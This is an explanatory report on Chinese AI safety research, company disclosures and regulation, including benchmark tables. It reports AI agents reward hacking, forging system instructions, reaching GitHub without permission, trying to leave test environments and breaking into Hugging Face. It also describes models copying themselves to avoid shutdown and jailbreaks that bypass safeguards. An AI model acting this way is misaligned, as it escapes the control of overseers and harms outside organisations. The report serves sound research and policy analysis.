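Chinese researchers have found that leading AI models are getting much better at tasks that could help an attacker, and that many of them refuse too few dangerous requests. Their results on loss of control are more contested. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai says that AI systems have already crossed a red line by copying themselves. The Shanghai AI Laboratory tested for the same risk in 2025 and reported that no model had crossed any red line.

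Most of this research tests existing models, both American and Chinese. Outside tests are often the best public evidence about Chinese models, because the companies publish few of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

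### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI's website for comparing models, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It tracks biological and chemical risks, as well as the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, which measures how well its safeguards work. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which is highest for capable models with weak safeguards.

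A made-up model shows how such an index behaves. Suppose the formula is as follows, which is a simplification and not necessarily Concordia's own:

risk = capability × (1 − safety ÷ 100)

A model with a capability of 80 and a safety score of 90 has a risk of 8. If its developer raises its capability to 88 without changing its safeguards, the risk rises by a tenth, to 8.8. If capability stays at 80 but safety falls to 70, the risk triples to 24. A much weaker model, with 40 on both scales, would also have a risk of 24. The risk score therefore doesn't distinguish a more knowledgeable model that usually refuses to help from a less knowledgeable one that usually complies.

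Concordia's first results, for the third quarter of 2025, appear in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Over the previous year, the highest risk index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Because this measure tracks the highest index so far, an increase caused by one company's reckless model would remain even if every later model were safer.

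Results for individual developers were more mixed. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and the Chinese start-up MiniMax, then fell. The largest increases were in loss-of-control risk for Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, and in biological risk for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Most models had weak safeguards, as the table shows. A "jailbreak" is a prompt meant to get around a model's safeguards.

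| Test | What it measures | Strong results | Weak results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 50% |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
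| StrongReject | Resisting 31 kinds of jailbreak | 40% scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

The two biology tests seem to measure the same skill but give quite different results, so a model's safety score depends a lot on which questions Concordia chooses. The honesty test also measures loss of control only indirectly. Concordia uses it as an early warning because a dishonest model may misstate its abilities or intentions, but a perfectly honest model could still take unauthorised actions and report them accurately.

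In the monitor's results, reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, scored far higher than other models on capability but about the same on safety. This suggests that training models to solve problems better doesn't also make them safer.

Concordia also found that open-weight models generally scored about as well as proprietary ones on capability and safety, although the most capable models were mostly proprietary. An open-weight model can still pose more risk than a proprietary one with the same safety score, because users can remove the safeguards that the tests measure.

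According to Concordia AI's 2026 report *AI Safety in China*, safeguards against misuse improved in the first quarter while loss-of-control safety stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect. A developer can collect dangerous requests, train a model to refuse them and check the results within days. Listing all the ways an agent might evade its supervisors is much harder.

In August Concordia AI reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes in the tests or the scale, because Concordia had launched a second version of the platform on 19 July. An index of this kind can also triple without any gain in ability, as the made-up model shows. The August result is a reason to look closely at the models that crossed the threshold, but it doesn't mean AI became several times more dangerous in a few months.

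### The Shanghai laboratory's red and yellow lines

The Shanghai AI Laboratory sorts models into zones instead of giving them an index. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a paper on Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law. The paper proposes a "yellow line" to warn that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability, short of the "red line" it should never cross. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and those above it stricter safety procedures.

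Under the laboratory's framework, a developer can release a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend its development, deployment or both.

The framework's lines depend on where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For instance, a model that can find mistakes in a laboratory procedure is a small risk on a drug company's closed network and a larger one if anyone can download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adds a fourth consideration, the resilience of society, and calls for more cautious thresholds for open-weight models because the developer can't control them after release. Tse works for Concordia, and his co-authors include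 staff of the developer Z.ai.

These are reasonable questions, but two careful people could answer them differently. According to the 2024 paper, researchers would first have to agree on what the risks are and where the boundaries should be.

The laboratory published its first results in July 2025 in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. No model crossed a red line. Some crossed the yellow line in at least one of the other five areas, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

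Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in an update also titled *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The 13 models were all available by the end of January 2026, and eight came from Chinese companies and five from American ones. The cyber test has 32 simulated environments, and an AI agent gets up to five attempts at each challenge.

In the simplest challenges, the agent faces one computer with one known flaw. In others it must pick out vulnerable computers from a network that also contains secure ones, break into several in sequence, or get past an up-to-date firewall. The mixed networks and the sequences each count for 30% of the overall score, and the single flaws and the firewalls for 20% each. Ten of the 13 models have scores.

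| Model | Single flaws, of 17 | Mixed networks | Attacks in sequence | Firewalls | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 6 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 (ByteDance) | 6 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 7 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.161 |
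| MiniMax-M2.1 | 6 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B (ByteDance) | 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | 4 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.012 |

The paper's text doesn't match this table. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past any of the three firewalls, but the table shows Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax each getting past one. They also name Seed-OSS as the worst performer, although Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower. If the text is right about the firewalls, Claude's score falls to about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's to 0.21, just above Qwen3-Max's. The order of the ten models stays the same.

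The scoring also differs slightly from its description. Each challenge is supposed to count as 0 or 1, but seven mixed networks scored that way can't average 0.05. The team presumably gave partial credit for breaking into some of the computers.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently pose a higher risk in automated attacks, and the top four models are all ones they label as reasoning models. But they label Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 as "standard", although both reason before answering. If those two were relabelled, reasoning models would rank both first and last.

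A more reliable finding is that in networks mixing secure and vulnerable computers, agents often got stuck investigating the secure ones, even when they could exploit the same flaw on a computer by itself. Gemini 3 Pro exploited more flaws on single computers than GPT-5.2 did, but scored less than half as high on mixed networks. Tests with only vulnerable targets will therefore overstate what an agent could do to a real company.

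The team also found that no model could complete a whole chain of break-ins. That finding is already out of date, because the best American models completed most of the British government's simulated attack in July 2026.

The same report includes work on defence. One AI agent attacks a website and writes up the flaw it used, and another uses the write-up to repair the code. A repair counts only if the attack then fails and the website still works, so the defender can't win by shutting the site down. Liu and colleagues say this contest leads to more successful repairs. However, the defender has the attacker's write-up and the source code, which the owner of a hacked website wouldn't always have.

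In another experiment, the laboratory measured how far models could shift each other's opinions in conversation. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. A new training method reduced the shifts by up to 62% without reducing the models' general capabilities. It's unclear how much this would help people, because a model that changes its answer after a long argument may only be following a pattern in the text.

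### Have models already copied themselves?

An AI system replicates itself if it sets up a complete working copy without human help. Researchers worry about this because switching off one machine won't stop a system that is also running on others.

The Fudan group first reported in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, that systems built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 could replicate themselves, although both models were smaller and weaker than the leading ones. It also reported that the systems could use this ability to avoid a shutdown and create a chain of copies. The group warned that people might eventually lose control of AI systems that took over more and more computers.

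Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) extended the tests to 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate themselves. Models with greater general capability tended to be better at it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on similar tasks and rated the risk as minimal. The Fudan researchers say they used the same protocol.

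If small open-weight models can do something that stronger closed models apparently can't, the tests probably differ in some important way, possibly in how easily the model can get to its own files. A system that runs on an open-weight model may already have access to those files, and copying files to another computer is an ordinary administrative task. A closed model would first have to steal its own parameters from its developer's servers. The software around the model also gives it tools, and good tools could account for part of Fudan's result.

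Another objection is that the ability to replicate is only part of the danger. To escape control, a system would also have to copy itself without being asked, find computers to run on, and avoid being noticed. The Fudan researchers can answer that the ability to replicate comes first, and that it is better to find it before the other abilities appear. They present their findings as a "time buffer" for governments to agree on rules.

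Much of the disagreement between Fudan and the Shanghai laboratory is about what a red line is. The Fudan group considers a red line crossed once a system demonstrates that it can replicate itself. The laboratory's framework defines a red line as an unacceptable outcome, so the ability alone does not cross it. Both could therefore be right about the same model by their own definitions. A government that promised to respect "red lines" without defining them could choose either meaning.

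The laboratory now tests a model's tendency to replicate itself as well as its ability to do so, according to AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The 2026 update added a scenario in which resources are limited and the model faces repeated threats of termination. This comes closer to what people fear, a system that copies itself to survive. The results will still depend on how the testers write the scenario, because a model may treat a vivid threat as a cue to what they want it to do.

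Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks from open-weight models because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes loss of control more likely than selling access to a proprietary model does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Fudan's first study gives some reason for doubt, since both its models were open-weight, and a model can copy itself more easily when its weights are free to download. Z.ai, which helped write the framework, also has a commercial interest in open releases. But copying is only one route to loss of control, and a system that escaped from a leading American laboratory would probably be far more capable.

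### Agents that learn the wrong lesson

Some of the strongest recent Chinese research is on why agents misbehave without being told to. A common cause is reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task the score is supposed to measure. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without finishing the race.

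The same problem arises in practice with coding agents. Suppose a developer rewards an agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. The agent can earn the reward by writing a better program or by finding a shortcut that passes the tests but leaves the program broken. The developer can add more tests, but the agent may then find a shortcut that passes those too.

In a June 2026 paper on how to reward coding agents reliably, Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect objective". Colville cites the paper in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* and compares it with OpenAI's finding that reward hacking was a main reason its agents broke into Hugging Face. He works for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which often criticises China, but here he finds the same fault in American and Chinese models.

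The Qwen team's conclusion is unusually frank coming from a company that sells coding agents. It is also stronger than a study of coding alone can support, because some objectives are easier to specify than others. Even if some reward hacking is inevitable, developers can still make it rarer or catch it before it does harm.

The Shanghai laboratory studied a related problem that it calls "misevolution". Many agents keep notes on past tasks and write small tools to use again. An agent may record a shortcut because it worked once and then repeat it where it is dangerous, or reuse a tool that contains a security flaw. Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection. If this holds outside experiments, a company can't assume that an agent it has approved will still be safe months later.

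Liu and colleagues also report a more reassuring result, from agents that used OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The agents read other agents' posts and could change their own behaviour in response. The researchers saw little sign that this made the agents less safe, but say only that it "may not" do so.

Bad training data did more damage, making a model dishonest in unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its training examples were flawed. Reducing that share made the models only slightly more honest, so a developer may have to remove nearly all the flawed examples. Companies that adapt an open-weight model with data from the internet would find this difficult. Tse and colleagues cite other research showing that even harmless, widely used datasets can weaken a model's safeguards.

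The laboratory has also begun to look inside models for the causes of such failures. Its DeepSight project combines safety tests that draw on more than 25 datasets with a program for diagnosing what goes wrong inside the model. Developers could use this to learn whether two models fail the same test for the same reason, in which case one repair might work for both.

### Biology and chemistry

Models already do better than biologists on some written tests. Concordia found that four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, beat human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Two, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, also beat the experts at planning gene-cloning experiments. On questions about DNA and protein sequences, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5, below the experts' 79.

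The UK AI Security Institute has reached much the same conclusion. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory procedures, troubleshooting laboratory work and answering open-ended questions. This agreement makes it less likely that Concordia's result comes from one badly written test, though both organisations could have overlooked the same problem.

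Even with correct answers from a chatbot, a beginner would still need materials, equipment and the manual skill to carry out each step of making a biological weapon, so neither finding means that a beginner could make one. Written tests show that a lack of expert advice is becoming less of an obstacle, and Concordia's refusal tests show that many models give that advice fairly readily.

In Concordia's data, biological risk rose more than twice as fast as chemical risk. Scores on a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons rose only slightly over the year to late 2025, and most models scored about the same. Refusal rates hardly improved either. Yet according to *AI Safety in China #24*, the Chinese government's arms control white paper warned about AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses but didn't address AI's role in biological attacks.

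The biology results also show how the choice of threshold matters. Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of frontier open-weight models is mainly a danger from well-resourced groups, because adapting and running the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. This is true of the largest models, but o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, already beat the experts in late 2025. If open-weight models of modest size reach the same level, their users won't need a large data centre.

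### How the topics compare with research abroad

Chinese and foreign researchers mostly test for the same dangers. Concordia and the Shanghai laboratory both cover the UK institute's main areas, which are chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to act autonomously. The two communities also write some documents together. For example, Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science.

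Some of this overlap comes from shared tests and methods. American researchers wrote several of the tests that Concordia uses, including CyBench, which the Shanghai laboratory also uses. The Fudan group says it followed the methods of American companies. Using the same tests makes results easier to compare, but also means Chinese researchers may miss whatever the American designers missed.

Topics that were rare in China in 2024 have become more common. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* summarises a survey by Concordia AI, which found that in the year to June 2025 the number of frontier safety papers rose from 11 to 26 a month and the number of research groups tripled. Researchers had become active in interpretability, detecting deception by AI, and "superalignment" (keeping AI that is smarter than people aligned with human aims). Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19*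 (2025) had already highlighted papers on superalignment from the first three months of that year.

Control, the study of how to use a powerful AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers, may be the clearest example of a topic that is still rarer in China. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international list of research priorities, has separate chapters on control, risk assessment, building trustworthy systems and making society more resilient. The best-known Chinese projects are mostly about risk assessment. Another of these projects is *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large set of tests from Zeng Yi's institute in Beijing and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in February.

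The evidence for this difference is weak. Tests produce scores and rankings that newsletters can easily report, so foreigners are more likely to hear about them than about a technical paper on monitoring agents. Chinese researchers may also do similar work under other names, such as cybersecurity. Concordia's surveys count only Chinese papers, and a reliable comparison would require sorting Chinese and foreign papers by the same rules.

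## What do Chinese AI companies do about severe risks?

Chinese AI companies have made much the same safety promises as American ones, but publish far less about whether they keep them. Some began to do more in the second half of 2026. Z.ai delayed the full release of a model because it was so good at hacking, and Moonshot deliberately made one of its models worse at hacking. Most of the new measures concern cyberattacks, and the companies have published very little about biological weapons.

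### Promises that nobody checks

AI developers from around the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company promised to set limits in advance on the risk of severe harm it would accept, to test its models against those limits, and not to develop or release a model it couldn't keep within them. It also promised to publish a framework explaining this by February 2025. The Chinese start-up Z.ai signed in Seoul, and two others, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed later.

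In December 2024, an industry alliance that belongs to CAICT released a Chinese set of AI safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments, according to AI Frontiers. Companies repeated the promises in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation, but DeepSeek didn't take part.

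No public body appears to check whether the signatories keep their word. CnAISDA isn't set up to test models, and CAICT mostly tests those that companies volunteer. By October 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled its pledge, according to AI Frontiers, which also called compliance elsewhere patchy. By November 2025 at least 12 companies worldwide had safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek still hadn't published one in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The 17 companies' commitments have still earned some credit abroad. The 2026 edition of the international report mentions them, as China Daily pointed out.

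American companies mostly published their frameworks and then loosened them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Outsiders could see these changes because the earlier versions were public, but most Chinese companies have no earlier public version to compare.

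### What the companies reveal about their agents

American developers usually release a new frontier model with a "system card", a document that describes the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had published a full set of tests for such abilities alongside a frontier text model. Chinese developers do some safety work out of public view. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with preparing for incidents and limiting threats from models it uses internally. Alibaba divides safety work between its Qwen team and its security team.

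Chinese companies are more open in their technical papers, especially about reward hacking. They have a commercial reason to study it, because an agent that learns to cheat on its training tests hasn't learned to do the job. Colville reviewed the 2026 papers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. The company reported that an agent without permission to use the code-sharing site GitHub found another way to reach it, tried to forge system instructions, and brought down some of DeepSeek's internal systems. DeepSeek has also worked on ways to reduce this behaviour, a subject Concordia's newsletter AI Safety in China covered in October.

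Other companies disclosed less. Xiaomi and Z.ai reported that their agents had looked for answers outside the test environment. Moonshot admitted that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early testing, but didn't say whether K3 also looked for answers outside the test environment. When Frontier Security, an American start-up, left K3 a route to GitHub in August, the model immediately used it. MiniMax has written frankly about models that cheat at mathematical proofs, but hasn't discussed whether its agents try to leave their test environments.

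In a September paper, Alibaba also compared its Qwen3.8 with competitors' models and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave a closed test environment, ahead of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Alibaba competes with all three companies, but it reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts too. It didn't measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

No Chinese developer has reported that a model broke out of a properly secured environment or attacked an outside organisation, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed security incidents involving their agents in 2026, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Among Chinese models, Kimi K3 came closest when it bypassed the controls of a UK AI Security Institute test environment in August, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

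This cleaner record is hard to interpret. Chinese agents may have caused fewer incidents because they are less capable, or their developers may have kept incidents quiet. Chinese companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but don't have to disclose them publicly. American companies have no general federal duty to disclose incidents publicly either, and the public first heard about the July break-in from Hugging Face, not OpenAI.

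### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's missing data

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety as a public reason for a delay (eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

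The delay was short, and Z.ai announced its length before it could have known the test results. A company prepared to cancel the release would more likely have said that the date depended on what the testers found. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Z.ai can't do the same for GLM-5.3 now that anyone can download it.

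Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, removing data about hacking from the model's training but keeping general coding data. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar unrestricted version. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*.

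The restricted model failed twice as often as the unrestricted one, but it still passed four times out of five and beat its predecessor. Moonshot slowed the growth in its models' hacking ability without reversing it. The company says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This limit is relative, so as American models get better at hacking, Moonshot can release more dangerous models without breaking it. Moonshot also had a legal reason for caution, because the government had just proposed a ban on exporting some AI hacking technology.

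ByteDance's new department for AI data and safety may have less to do with severe risks than its name suggests. It ranks alongside Seed, the division that develops ByteDance's models, and grew out of a data team from 2023. Its known work is finding, cleaning, generating and quality-checking training data, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Colville reported in October that ByteDance was also expanding its safety testing. Good data work can make a model safer, as Moonshot's experiment shows, but ByteDance hasn't shown that this is the department's purpose.

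### How the models do in outside tests

CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models in 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", apparently the safest grade. People without expert skills got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40% of the time.

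CAICT belongs to a ministry that promotes the AI industry, and it needs companies to cooperate. That may be why it kept most of the results anonymous. As a result, customers can't tell which models to avoid. In the 2026 round, companies register their own models and CAICT issues certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). A company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. Still, CAICT reported serious faults in leading Chinese models, which makes its ratings more believable than if it had praised them.

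Foreign governments have mostly measured what Chinese models can do. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models in government tests, and the US institute estimates that GLM-5.3 is about four months behind on cyber tasks. A lag makes a model less dangerous, but it isn't evidence of how careful the developer was.

DeepSeek does badly on tests of its safeguards. According to AI Under Heaven, the UK institute found DeepSeek's safeguards against hacking very easy to get round. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts, including on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

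GLM-5.3 has had the most attention because it is the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular, an AI security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos, which it doesn't offer to the general public.

| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | American model |
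|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Working attacks on part of Google Chrome | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of a program | 4% of tasks | Claude Mythos: 6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different test |

The differences in Anthropic's results are small enough to be chance. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, notes that the second test used only 100 tasks. GLM-5.3 succeeded at four, and Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at none. Irregular's tests show a much wider gap, which fits the British finding that open models fall further behind on longer attacks.

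The testers report different refusal rates for GLM-5.3. Irregular says the model refused none of the offensive tasks, while Anthropic found that the unmodified model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do. Both may be right, because Z.ai designed the safeguards to allow legitimate security testing, and a model could easily misclassify Irregular's simulations as that. But Anthropic also found that one simple technique got past the refusals in 64% of attempts and another in 92%.

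Anthropic gains if people think open Chinese models are dangerous, because it sells closed models, was preparing to go public, and wants stricter rules for the whole industry. But its finding about refusals went against that interest, which makes that finding more credible. The American government also has a reason to emphasise the weaknesses of Chinese models, and Irregular's business depends on companies worrying about AI security. The UK institute has less at stake commercially, but it works closely with its American counterpart.

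### Grades for the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies' safety practices. For its July 2026 index, seven reviewers looked at 37 indicators for nine developers and gave grades that convert to a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
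| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

Nationality only partly explains these scores. Z.ai and Alibaba scored above xAI, an American company, and did better than Meta on current harms, which include results on safety benchmarks. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which depends on the tests they run and whether they allow outside examination. The gap between the two categories suggests that Z.ai's and Alibaba's models behave better than one would expect from the companies' paperwork.

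The index rewards disclosure, so a company that tests carefully in private will score badly. It also favours companies that cooperate with the Institute. One indicator is whether a company answered the Institute's survey, and only Z.ai did among the three Chinese companies. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the Institute's own campaigning affects the results a little. The reviewers weren't all Western, as they included Zeng Yi, who runs Beijing's safety institute.

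The reviewers stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai's delay, Moonshot's data removal and ByteDance's new department. OpenAI's grade also doesn't account for the July break-in at Hugging Face.

### After the weights are public

If Anthropic discovers that criminals are using Claude, it can close their accounts, watch for similar requests and update its safeguards. Z.ai can do the same when people use GLM-5.3 on its servers, but not when they run downloaded copies. It can't fix those copies, and withdrawing the weights wouldn't remove them, as Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* explains.

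When Anthropic's researchers altered GLM-5.3's weights to remove its safeguards, its refusal rate fell to 6%, and it could still do most of its normal work. Running the altered model at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* in Tom's Hardware. This would stop many amateurs, but probably not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

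Moonshot's approach suits open release better than adding refusals, because users can't recover knowledge that the model never learned. Someone with the right data could still train the model on it, but that takes more work than removing a refusal. Z.ai and Moonshot would both have to do their most important safety work before release, and delaying a release only helps if they are willing to act on what they find.

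Open release has advantages for safety too. Moonshot argues that it lets more organisations inspect and secure their own software. After the July break-in, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate because more tightly restricted American models had been less helpful.

Alibaba and ByteDance have kept some of their best models closed, which would let them monitor and restrict users much as OpenAI does. Releasing models openly therefore can't explain why these two companies publish so little about severe risks.

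### Why they disclose less

A lack of money is a poor explanation. Chinese companies have smaller budgets and less computing power than their American rivals, which makes it harder to test frontier models thoroughly. But Alibaba is rich, and DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan (more than $7 billion) in 2026, according to ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026). xAI also has plenty of money, and it got an F. Publishing a safety framework or a whistleblower policy costs very little, and DeepSeek has published neither.

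Commercial pressure probably matters more. Graylin and colleagues found that text models earn little in China and that companies increasingly depend on customers abroad, who can easily switch to a rival's free model. Developers in that position have good reason to release quickly and little reason to publicize their models' faults. Z.ai is a good test because a Bloomberg analyst called its finances "completely unsustainable" on the day it announced the delay. The company still went ahead with the delay, but held back only the weights, for two weeks.

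The third explanation is that China's content rules take up the time of people who could be working on severe risks. A substantial part of the testing that the CAC requires is for conformity with the Party's definition of safety, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26*. CAICT has observed that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with laws and values, while foreign ones emphasise frontier risks. When CAICT and the payments company Ant Group examined DeepSeek's R1, they measured, among other things, how much of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive subjects (6%). This explanation is plausible, but companies don't publish how many people they employ on each kind of work.

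The best-supported explanation is that nobody with power over the companies has demanded more disclosure. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, says that Chinese rules on frontier AI rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and don't require regular attempts to make models misbehave. The Future of Life Institute criticises Chinese companies for leaving the matter to regulators, and notes that several American companies published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Mistral is a partial exception, because it is based in the EU but came last.

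Chinese officials may also prefer to receive safety information themselves. Z.ai once ran a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, and said all of them were already public. The list has since disappeared from its website, where Z.ai now says that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Colville takes this as a sign that companies can disclose only what the government permits, although no order to remove the list is publicly known. If he is right, companies could get much better at managing severe risks without outsiders being able to tell.

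## Which AI risks does the Chinese state regulate?

China's binding rules mostly cover what AI services tell the public, how companies label AI-made content, and how chatbots treat children and emotionally dependent users. Official guidance has covered loss of control over AI since 2024, in stronger terms each year, but no binding rule yet appears to require companies to test for it. The government has begun drafting a compulsory safety standard for AI agents, which could be the first to require such tests.

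### Before a public launch

The main binding rules are the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI. They cover services for the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment and file with the CAC. Nearly every public chatbot meets this condition. The duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public, not on how capable its model is, so a very capable model that stays inside a laboratory needs no filing.

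The detailed tests come from the TC260 document of February 2024 that CSET translated. The national standard of 2025 kept its list of 31 risks. Under the 2024 text, a company goes through these steps:

1. It checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, of which 96% must be acceptable, and drop any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful material.
2. It compiles at least 10,000 keywords to block and at least 2,000 test questions.
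3. It puts at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
4. It checks refusals in both directions. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. The second group includes questions about Chinese history, politics and customs, so a model that refuses everything sensitive will fail.
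5. It sends its results, keywords and questions to the CAC's provincial office, which runs its own tests and passes the application to Beijing.
6. After the CAC accepts the filing, the company can launch. It must then keep its questions up to date, and stop and report illegal output.

A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed usually only has to register the app with the provincial office.

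| Category of risk | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, religion, sex or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets |
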